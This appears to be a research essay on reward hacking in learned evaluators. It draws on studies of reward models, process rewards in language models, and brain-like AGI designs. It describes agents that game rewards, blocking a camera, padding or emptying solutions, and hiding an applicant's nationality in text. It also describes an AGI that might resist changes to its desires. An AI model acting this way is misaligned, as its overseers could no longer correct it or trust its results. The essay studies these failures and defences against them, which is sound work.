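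A sum of this kind is also easy to inflate. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of someone who wants a golden laptop and tells themselves that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. If the laptop contributes +4 and its price −6, the total is −2, and adding +3 for helping people raises it to +1. Later overrides may reflect the pleasure of owning the laptop or the pain of paying for it, but they don't separately test whether the purchase helped anyone, so the +3 can persist through many purchases. Turner calls this motivated reasoning, and it can happen without a hidden planner.

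### Wanting a good plan and wanting a good rating

In 2022 Turner argued against designing an AI to seek high ratings from an evaluator. He imagines a mother who can choose what her child cares about. If the child cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard, he has a reason to look for behavior that would deceive her. A child who cares about working hard hears his friends discussing a video game before school, predicts that the conversation will distract him in math class, and leaves to ask a classmate about a math problem.

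The second child still evaluates plans, but a high rating isn't his goal. An AI that wanted the rating itself would search for inputs on which the evaluator is wrong. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter. He therefore thought designers should avoid this arrangement rather than try to perfect the evaluator.

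One correspondent objected that the argument proves too much. An evaluator could give 1 point for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in an exactly specified way and 0 for everything else, and maximizing that score would be safe. Turner accepted the example and narrowed his claim to plans that the designers couldn't have specified themselves, which are the ones they would need an advanced AI to find.

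Another correspondent objected to the example of the second child. The child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. He would then die because he overrated a plan, even though he never cared about ratings. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that the child doesn't look for such errors and that intelligent people generally want to avoid them.

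The surgery example also includes an error that a better evaluator would not fix. The child may be right to value hard work but wrong about what an untrained friend can do with a scalpel. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats faulty rewards and faulty world models as separate problems. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward function but not in the world model's probabilities, so some results about faulty rewards do not hold for faulty world models. A planner that imagines the consequences of its thoughts, as Byrnes's does, can make both kinds of error.

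Turner's distinction is real, but selection is dangerous even when nothing is trying to fool the critics. Choosing the highest-rated of four candidates was enough to make the robot policies' success collapse. The distinction does affect how long and how skillfully the search continues. Someone who considers six plans for getting a job done stops when one looks good. Turner also describes a man who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds, and whose search improves as he studies psychology and neuroscience to delude himself better.

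In Byrnes's theory, valence steers thoughts whether or not the person cares about valence. People can behave like either of Turner's characters. Some pursue a pleasant feeling by any means available, while Byrnes refuses to try cigarettes so that the reward won't change what he wants. The dispute is mostly about designs and thought experiments, and neither discussion includes data on how often people search for their own evaluators' mistakes.

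### An accurate forecast can also mislead

So far the trouble has come from wrong predictions. A correct forecast of future reward can do just as much harm if the agent collects the forecast as a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an example that has only three states:

| State | In a holiday version | True reward per day |
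|---|---|---|
| Common state | An ordinary day | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | A day of packing | −1 |
| Terminal goal | A day at the beach | M |

The agent can stay or move. A move from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. From packing, a move always leads to the beach, and after the beach the agent always returns to ordinary life. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per day.

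Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 ordinary days before it packs for one day and goes to the beach for one. It earns 99 points every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. Packing forever is the worst policy and earns −1 a day.

Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except that it gives M/20, here 5 points, for a day of packing. Under this reward, packing forever earns 5 points a day, while going to the beach whenever possible earns 105 points every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day. The agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore packs forever and gets the lowest possible true reward.

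The trap depends on how rare the beach is. An extended version by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) gives a sufficient condition. Writing r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ for the learned rewards of the three states in order, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if r̂₂ is greater than both r̂₁ and

(r̂₁ + εr̂₃) / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, any packing reward above 0.99 traps the agent. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 9.1, so the mistaken 5 points would do no harm. A packing reward of M/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19.

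### How much confusion does it take?

Packing could receive a reward in this way because it has a high value. Marklund and colleagues measure value as the total future reward above the long-run average. If we set the value of an ordinary day to 0, packing is worth about 97 and the beach about 99, since someone who is packing is one day away from 100 points. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward with value if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

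r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. In the holiday example, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. At β = 0.05, packing has a learned reward of about 3.9, although its true reward is −1.

Their first theorem generalizes this within the example. If β never falls below a fixed positive amount, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that maximizes the learned reward earns −1. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which means ε below about 0.033 and M above 900 when β is 0.1. Values within these limits guarantee the trap, but it can also occur outside them, as in the holiday example.

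Two further theorems explain how a reward model could acquire the error from people. Someone who compares two cars may consider how well each will age. If people judge a short recording by the rewards in it plus the value of the situation where it ends, while the training method assumes that they judged only the rewards, the model attributes the value to the reward. Suppose people compare single moves from the same starting state, the comparisons connect all the states, and there is unlimited data. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent that maximizes this reward always earns −1, provided that

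M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. Longer recordings would produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too.

The theorems about misalignment cover only the three-state example. The researchers expect misalignment elsewhere if a very rewarding state is hard to revisit while a valuable but unrewarding one is easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also doubt that a real reward model would be an exact mixture of reward and value.

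Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from a more complicated environment comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, on which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a learned reward in 2018. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key that would complete the level. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window without catching him. Marklund and colleagues attribute part of that failure to a different error, because the agent sometimes jumped and missed, and apparently received learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

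### Why don't people stop halfway up the stairs?

Byrnes's valence signal mixes reward and value by design. If someone climbing the stairs to get a sweater has a forecast of 5, valence is 5 at every moment on the stairs. An agent that tried to accumulate as much valence as possible could stop halfway up and keep accumulating valence from the prospect of the sweater forever.

People don't usually do this. One possible reason is that innate circuitry eventually overrides an expectation that nothing fulfills, just as it stops releasing digestive enzymes when no food arrives. Another is that the positive valence belongs to the thought "I'm going to get my sweater", and keeping that thought means continuing to climb. Stopping would be a different thought with its own valence. Imagination has no such safeguard, so someone can enjoy planning a trip for years without ever booking it.

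The second and third theorems don't apply directly to the brain, because innate circuits don't learn rewards by fitting people's choices. The first theorem applies to any reward that contains a share of value, wherever that reward came from. So whether a brain falls into the trap depends on whether it learns to seek high valence or increases in valence.

### Paying for progress instead of position

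Rewarding changes in value avoids the trap. Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it often goes wrong. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose rider received a reward for getting closer to a goal. The rider learned to circle around the goal, collecting the reward on each approach. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for every move from s to s′:

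γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the potential of every state after the starting state s₀ is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded and the task never ends, the discounted total of all bonuses is −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every policy, so the bonuses can't make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

If the holiday values are used as potentials, without discounting, starting to pack earns a bonus of 97, going to the beach earns another 2, and returning to ordinary life brings a penalty of 99, so the round trip adds up to zero. Another day of packing earns no bonus because the potential hasn't changed, so the agent receives only the true reward of −1 and has no reason to stay. For the cyclist, a penalty for moving away would cancel the reward for coming closer.

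With discounting, the arrangement also takes back the bonus from an agent that never stops packing. If γ = 0.9, starting to pack earns a bonus of 0.9 × 97 = 87.3. Each further day of packing subtracts 9.7, and the discounted sum of those penalties is also 87.3.

The error that trains a temporal-difference critic, r + γV(s′) − V(s), has the same form. It is the true reward plus a shaping bonus whose potential is the critic's value estimate. A brain that reinforced actions with this error would reward an improvement in prospects only once. Dopamine behaved this way in Campbell and colleagues' mice, since it didn't stay high while the researchers kept stimulating neurons that encode value. A steady, pleasant expectation would therefore bring no further reward, even if it was wrong.

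The bonuses cancel only if the brain learns from every rise and fall in valence, which Byrnes's pauses in learning could prevent. Suppose the idea of a vacation raises valence from 0 to 5 and a phone alarm returns it to 0. The changes cancel if the brain learns from both, but if it learns only from the rise, the habit of thinking about the vacation gains 5 points each time. Byrnes proposes the pauses for the valence predictor, and it is an open question whether they also affect how the brain learns such habits. If they do, the pauses that help people return to unfinished plans could also reward them for leaving those plans unfinished.

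Approximation errors also cause problems when an agent uses advantages as rewards. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best available action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. In the holiday example, moving on to the beach has an advantage of 0 and another day of packing has an advantage of about −1.97. Marklund and colleagues cite W. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that using exact advantages as rewards preserves the best policies. Learned approximations nevertheless led to poor performance in several tasks with a definite end. A likely reason is that all the best actions score close to 0, so a small positive error somewhere in a loop can make repeating the loop look better than finishing the task.

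### Language models that collect points for steps

Language models are a larger test of what happens when an agent adds up scores meant to judge its progress. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on such scores may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgments of whether each step in a math solution was correct. They then used it to train several language models by reinforcement learning. They compared the standard method, in which the return from a step is the sum of the reward model's scores from that step onwards, with a method in which the return is approximately the lowest of those scores.

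These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had specialized in math:

| Training signal | Average score on five math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 updates | About 30% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Correctness of final answers | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correctness on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

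With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The process reward model gave high scores to steps where the language model discussed how to approach a problem, and low scores to incorrect calculations. The language model learned to keep discussing without solving anything. This resembles packing forever, although the step scores were judgments of correctness, not forecasts of reward.

Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to add steps, since an extra step can never raise the minimum, but the policy can still gain by leaving steps out. After about 270 updates, the policy trained only on the lowest score began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow, so it gave these empty responses high scores. The 49.3% in the table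 comes from the best version saved during training, so it doesn't reflect this later failure.

Averaging has weaknesses too. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps rose steadily during training. Padding can raise an average whenever easy steps score higher than hard ones. For example, adding eight trivial steps that score 1 to two difficult steps that score 0.5 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9. Another method in the same tests divided the step rewards by the number of steps without penalizing short solutions, and the policy's solutions shrank to a single step.

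The textbook converts the estimated probability q that a step is correct into a reward of log q, so every uncertain step lowers the total. Ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct earn a total of −1.05, while a single step with a 50% chance earns −0.69. A policy that maximized the sum would prefer the single step. Summing step scores therefore favors padding when the scores are positive and omitting steps when they are negative, even if each score is accurate.

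Scores that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer are even closer to the three-state example, because they are values. If a policy adds a hundred useless steps while its chance of success stays at 60%, it earns 60 points for those steps when the reward at each step is the chance itself, and nothing when the reward is the change in that chance.

Occasional checks against the truth helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, much as occasional overrides might help a brain predictor. Only about 800 of the 8,000 training problems had known answers, yet adding checks on those problems prevented the empty replies and produced the best model. The checks gave the policy a true reward directly but did not retrain the process reward model. In Byrnes's theory, an override can both supply a true reward and retrain the predictor.

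The checks could also be exploited. In a run with another model and double the weight on the step scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in an answer the checker accepted. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such solutions no reward, but the policy then learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

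## What does each reading imply for brain-inspired AI designs?

Freezing a predictor keeps its errors from feeding back into its training, but a planner can then exploit the errors that remain. Further training corrects those errors, but the predictor also learns any flaws in its reward signal. The remedy for bootstrapping errors in a critic can therefore conflict with the remedy for overoptimization of a reward model.

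### A cleaning robot and its camera

Imagine a robot that earns reward according to how clean the floor looks to a camera on the ceiling. Its predictor has learned rough estimates for three plans:

| Plan | True worth | Reward from the camera | Predictor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the floor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sweep the dirt under the rug | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Cover the lens with a photo of a clean floor | 0 | 10 | 1 |

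If the designers freeze the predictor now, the robot will sweep dirt under the rug indefinitely, because that plan has the highest estimate. If the predictor keeps learning, the estimate for that plan falls to 2 and the robot starts vacuuming. But if the robot ever tries the photo, the estimate for the photo plan rises to 10. The floor then stays dirty even though the predictor has become more accurate about the reward.

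Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried both options in seven simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, a robot arm is meant to reach for a target but gets 50 bonus points if its tip stays in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary agents, which kept learning from the observed reward, exploited such flaws. The researchers also trained a reward model on early data that contained no exploits, froze it, and let the policy and critic keep learning from its scores. These agents matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

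One of the failures came in a task with a shortcut that the designers never want the agent to take, but that loses it points only when a supervisor is present. The early data always included a supervisor. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run of another task, a simulated walking robot's predicted return under the frozen model rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. Freezing works if the early data already contain what the predictor needs to learn, but designers may not know whether they do.

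### Too much sculpting or too little

Byrnes discusses this conflict most fully in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across a very wide range of tasks. Byrnes is writing about a future "brain-like" AGI that uses a learned model of the world to make plans and a learned critic to judge them.

Such a system would have two learning processes. One would learn facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other, which Byrnes calls sculpting, would use temporal-difference learning or something similar to change what the system wants, as when a person tries a new activity and enjoys it. An AGI needs the first process, but designers could pause sculpting, at least in some situations. He thinks the system could stay very capable with sculpting paused, because planning doesn't require new desires,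 although some habits might.

With too much sculpting, the system's desires fit the reward function so closely that it exploits the function's errors, which is called specification gaming. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the system could force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

Too little sculpting causes two other problems. Byrnes considers the lesser one to be path-dependence, where what the system ends up wanting depends on what it happened to learn before its desires stopped changing. A cleaning robot that first tries the photo trick on Tuesday will want to repeat it if learning stops on Wednesday, but not if learning stops on Monday. A designer who expects a system to maximize its reward can at least study the reward function in advance, but a system with partly formed desires is harder to predict.

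A system might also stop the updates itself. Byrnes describes a man who leads a disarmament project and refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. An AGI with long-term goals would usually have the same reason to protect its desires, whether or not its designers liked them. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age. One reader doubted that far more intelligent systems would welcome such changes, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

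The major problem is concept extrapolation. Concepts such as "helpfulness" and "human flourishing" are loose collections of associations that change as a system learns and can conflict in new situations. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might fit some of what we mean by helping a person and violate the rest. A person would think about the case and consult their social instincts. Byrnes suggests that an AGI without such instincts might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that it doesn't care about.

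Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When we ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, we are asking whether it seems good to us, so the concept appears to extend perfectly. But an AGI could have the concept without the moral reasoning behind it. Designers could look for a more precise concept, but it would also have to be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society from other dangerous AIs. He doesn't know of any that meets all three conditions.

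### Why the usual limits may not help

Regularization methods, such as stopping training early, keep a network from fitting noise in its data. They work when the pattern we want is simpler than the noise. Byrnes doubts that the desires we want an AI to have are simpler than the ones we don't want.

His example is the difference between "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people". Both rules require a model of what other people believe, but the second matches the feedback better, since people get annoyed only when they notice. If they notice 60 of 100 misleading answers, the second rule predicts the feedback on all 100, and the first on only 60. The system would probably learn the bad rule first, and stopping training early would preserve it.

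Byrnes argues that RLHF's KL penalty addresses a different problem because it limits how a system behaves, not what it wants. For example, he wants to visit Paris but never has, so a record of his past behavior wouldn't reveal the desire. He also expects that AGI will need unfamiliar strategies to compete with dangerous AIs, which a strong penalty would prevent. This objection depends on his forecast, and a designer who needs only a narrow tool could accept the restriction.

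A limit on behavior can fail even in a small task. For example, a cautious policy might score 10 points, a good policy 20 and an exploit 50, with divergences from the cautious policy of 0, 2 and 4. The good policy beats the cautious one only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 5, and beats the exploit only if it is above 15, so no penalty makes the good policy score best.

Opryshko and colleagues looked for workable penalties in four gridworlds, simple tasks on a board of squares. Each penalty used a KL divergence based on how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. In two of the gridworlds, no penalty ranked the good policy first in any of ten runs. In the other two, the share of runs with a workable penalty ranged from none to all, depending on the task and on how the researchers added randomness to the policies. They compared finished policies and didn't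 train any under the penalty. The result shows a limit of this kind of penalty in small tasks, but it doesn't measure how often the penalty fails in language models.

### Could an AI learn morality from culture?

One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that people learn much of their moral judgment from culture rather than from innate social instincts. For most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers came largely from explicit reasoning, and some people have thought about it for so long that they now feel it viscerally. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude learn from the same culture through text and already reason well about fairly unusual moral cases. The reader would rather the world be ruled by a being with Claude's morality than by a randomly selected person, and suggested finding a way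 to train such verbal judgments into a value function.

Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, which he thinks is mainly because they imitate human writing. But he expects reinforcement learning to become more influential, and eventually a new kind of AI that doesn't imitate people at all. He also thinks people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He says concern for distant strangers draws on compassion, whereas there is no comparable movement about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

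The reader's argument is strong for systems that learn from human text, and it seems to have had some effect on Byrnes, who said he might have been wrong about why moral concepts appear to extend so well. It is weaker for the systems Byrnes has in mind, because even if morality is entirely cultural, something has to make a system adopt the moral values it reads about as its own desires instead of just learning them as facts about people.

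### Editing the critic

One way to avoid a flawed reward is to insert a desire by hand. Byrnes described such a plan in 2023, and John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, had proposed a similar one in 2022. In Byrnes's version, designers examine the system's internal activity to find a concept such as "human flourishing" and edit the critic to assign it a very high value. They then stop the critic from learning or, more realistically, make sure that the inserted desire never fades and no other desire becomes comparably strong.

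Reward would still train the rest of the critic, but the designers would set its most important score, and the planner would search for plans that score well on it. Bootstrapping couldn't change that score, but the planner could still exploit the concept it's attached to. If designers give "clean floor" a value of 50 and limit every other desire to 10, the robot no longer has much reason to seek the camera's 10 points. But if its concept of a clean floor is partly based on the camera's picture, the photo could still earn most of the 50.

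This plan is the extreme case of too little sculpting, so concept extrapolation is its main weakness. The score stays the same, but what it applies to changes as the system learns about the world. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, based on arguments rather than tests. The frozen reward models provide some indirect evidence. They often worked, but in small simulated tasks where the system never had to rethink its concepts.

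### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Most reward functions depend only on actions and their visible results. Byrnes calls these reward functions behaviorist. Suppose an agent gains 5 points for stealing and loses 20 if it gets caught. If people catch 10% of thefts, the agent gains 3 points per theft on average, and that average rises as it gets better at hiding. If the reward function could also detect that the agent was thinking about a victim's suffering, and subtracted 8 points for it, the agent would lose 5 points per theft on average, and would lose 3 even if nobody ever noticed the theft.

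Byrnes argues that human compassion works this way. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. In his theory, this reaction comes from the learned detector of other people, and selfish acts towards absent people don't weaken that detector.

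Innate detectors of faces and voices would train this evaluator, while the planner would search for thoughts and plans that bring reward. The planner could exploit the evaluator, as it could any reward model. It could avoid thinking about the victims of its plans, or think of them as something other than people.

Byrnes considers rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking necessary for a safe brain-like AGI, but not sufficient. Curiosity is one such reward, and he expects it to make misalignment worse. His evidence is human behavior, but a reader guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that people behave well largely because they depend on others and fear punishment. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible. An engineer would still have to work out how to detect the relevant thoughts in an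 artificial network.

### A fixed cost with a trainable critic

Yann LeCun proposed a brain-inspired design that separates the two roles. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a hardwired intrinsic cost, which computes the agent's immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic, which predicts future values of that cost. The agent tries to keep the cost low over the long run. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) calls the trainable part "equivalent to a critic in RL".

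The intrinsic cost can't change, so learning can't corrupt it, as LeCun argues in the passages Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The critic can still drift or extrapolate badly, but the cost keeps supplying a signal that can correct it.

The hard part is writing the cost. LeCun suggests that it could include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as pleasure at people's joy and discomfort at their pain. Byrnes objects that an agent that dislikes running out of power has a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply. He also notes that nobody knows how to write joy or pain as code, so designers would probably have to train that part on examples.

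In his guess at how this could work, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are feeling joy and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counted as negative. The designers then freeze the network and build it into the intrinsic cost. If the five weights are equal in size, a pleasant afternoon might get 8 for joy, 7 for interaction, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a total of 26. If the robot straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they constantly thank it, the total could be 39, the highest possible.

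The frozen network is a reward model, and the agent can search for situations that the network scores incorrectly. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent enjoys films of happy people and learns to edit them, adding strange textures that make the network's score extremely high. The critic has the same weakness when the agent considers plans unlike anything it has tried. Experience may later correct the critic, but that is too late if a plan does permanent harm. Even then, the critic only gets better at predicting the intrinsic cost, including the part that favors the heroin. Byrnes is guessing at the details of an outline, so LeCun could avoid this version of the problem by specifying a better cost. Until he does, the objection that nobody has specified one still applies.

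### Checking an update before accepting it

Opryshko and colleagues proposed a compromise between freezing a predictor and letting it learn freely. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) first trains a reward model and a critic on data without exploits. It then checks new experiences whose reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction:

1. It copies the agent and trains one copy with the new experience and another without it, for the same number of steps.
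2. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's current reward model and critic.
3. It keeps the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

The score adds up the reward model's predictions for n steps, then uses the critic for everything afterwards. If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε_R and the critic by more than ε_Q, the score is wrong by at most

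[(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q

This assumes that the simulation is accurate and includes enough runs. With γ = 0.95, ε_R = 0.05 and ε_Q = 3, the limit is 2.9 for one step and about 1.4 for 30 steps. MCVL is certain to reject an experience that would lower the true return by more than twice the limit, or about 2.9 points with 30 steps. Simulating more steps helps here because it relies less on the critic, the less accurate part.

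MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. Training the copies for long enough was essential. A version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent exploits, because the reward model and critic already favored the exploit by the time the behavior changed. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward also worked less well, since some of those experiences were useful.

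MCVL relies heavily on its early training. In the task where the researchers varied that training, MCVL without it did no better than an ordinary agent. If the early reward model already overvalues something, such as speed boosts in a boat race, MCVL won't stop the agent from collecting boosts instead of finishing. In a task about watering tomatoes, a bucket made every tomato look watered, and MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a simulation that the bucket couldn't fool. MCVL's checks also made training on the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

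MCVL can also stop the cleaning robot from learning a correction it needs. If the robot tries the photo, MCVL predicts that learning from the reward of 10 would lead to a plan that the current predictor scores at only 1, and correctly rejects the experience. But if the robot sweeps dirt under the rug and gets 2 points instead of the predicted 6, learning from this would make it vacuum. The current predictor scores vacuuming at 5, which is less than 6, so MCVL rejects this experience too. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. The result resembles a trapped prior, except that the agent has the evidence it needs and discards it.

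### Optimizing one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit the optimizer instead of the evaluator. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favors the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so the agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of each step in advance. The overseer can be a person or a model trained on people's judgments.

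The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones.
- Another model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of the text and described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.
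- In a gridworld, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from not passing later rewards back to earlier steps. MONA has no bootstrapped targets, so errors can't add up along a chain of them. It also avoids one danger of using value as a reward, because the agent doesn't accumulate approval over time. In the holiday example, an overseer would approve more of leaving for the beach than of packing for another day, so the agent would leave.

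But MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. If covering the camera immediately earned the cleaning robot 10 points, MONA could teach it to cover the camera. The programming model could also write a program that just recognized the tests and printed the expected answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to evaluate. They also lose good strategies that the overseer can't recognize, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for much more capable future systems, not for those of 2025.

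MONA's safety also depends on where approval comes from. When the researchers based approval of a rewritten loan application on the decision a frozen model then made, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the text. Approval has to depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. A brain-like critic trained on the system's own results would therefore make a poor overseer, even if its predictions were accurate.

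Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the gridworld. Approval was one classifier's estimate of the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior, minus another's estimate of the chance that it belonged to the exploit. In the original data, a neural network trained in the ordinary way exploited the camera 91.5% of the time, while one trained with ideal approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

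This result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the exploit back.

### What would a designer need to measure?

The risks of each of these designs depend on how a designer uses it and on three properties that the designer can measure.

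Designers should measure how often ground truth arrives separately for each kind of plan. If 95% of plans are routine and always produce a result that can correct the evaluator, while the other 5% never do, the average is high but errors about the unusual plans persist. The results also have to be accurate. The cleaning robot's camera supplies a reward after every plan, including the one that tricks the camera, so the designers also need to inspect the floor themselves. If 1% of plans involve an exploit, 300 random inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It makes sense to keep updating the evaluator when results are frequent and reliable, but if they are frequent and easy to manipulate, further updates teach it to favor the manipulation.

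Designers can test whether the evaluator's output becomes reward by raising that output by 1 for 100 steps and adding up the change in the reward that the agent receives. A diagram of the system may not show this, because one predictor can influence reward through another. If the total rises by 100, the agent can gain reward just by staying in situations that look promising. If reward is 1 higher at the start, 1 lower at the end and unchanged in between, the system rewards only changes in how promising the situation looks.

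**How far do plans leave the evaluator's training data?** The KL divergence between policies covers only what a system does or is likely to do. A planner may consider thousands of plans for each one it carries out, so designers need to examine the candidates too, especially those with the highest scores. They also can't rely on their own sense of what the evaluator will find unfamiliar. Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in a gridworld from one to ten. This changed only how the gridworld looked, but the reward model's predictions became much less accurate and MCVL missed more exploits. A better test would group plans by how unfamiliar they are to the evaluator's network, then have people or a trusted simulation judge a sample from each group. If the evaluator's ranking of the plans in a group no longer matches those judgments, the planner shouldn't act on plans from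 that group until the evaluator has learned from new judgments.
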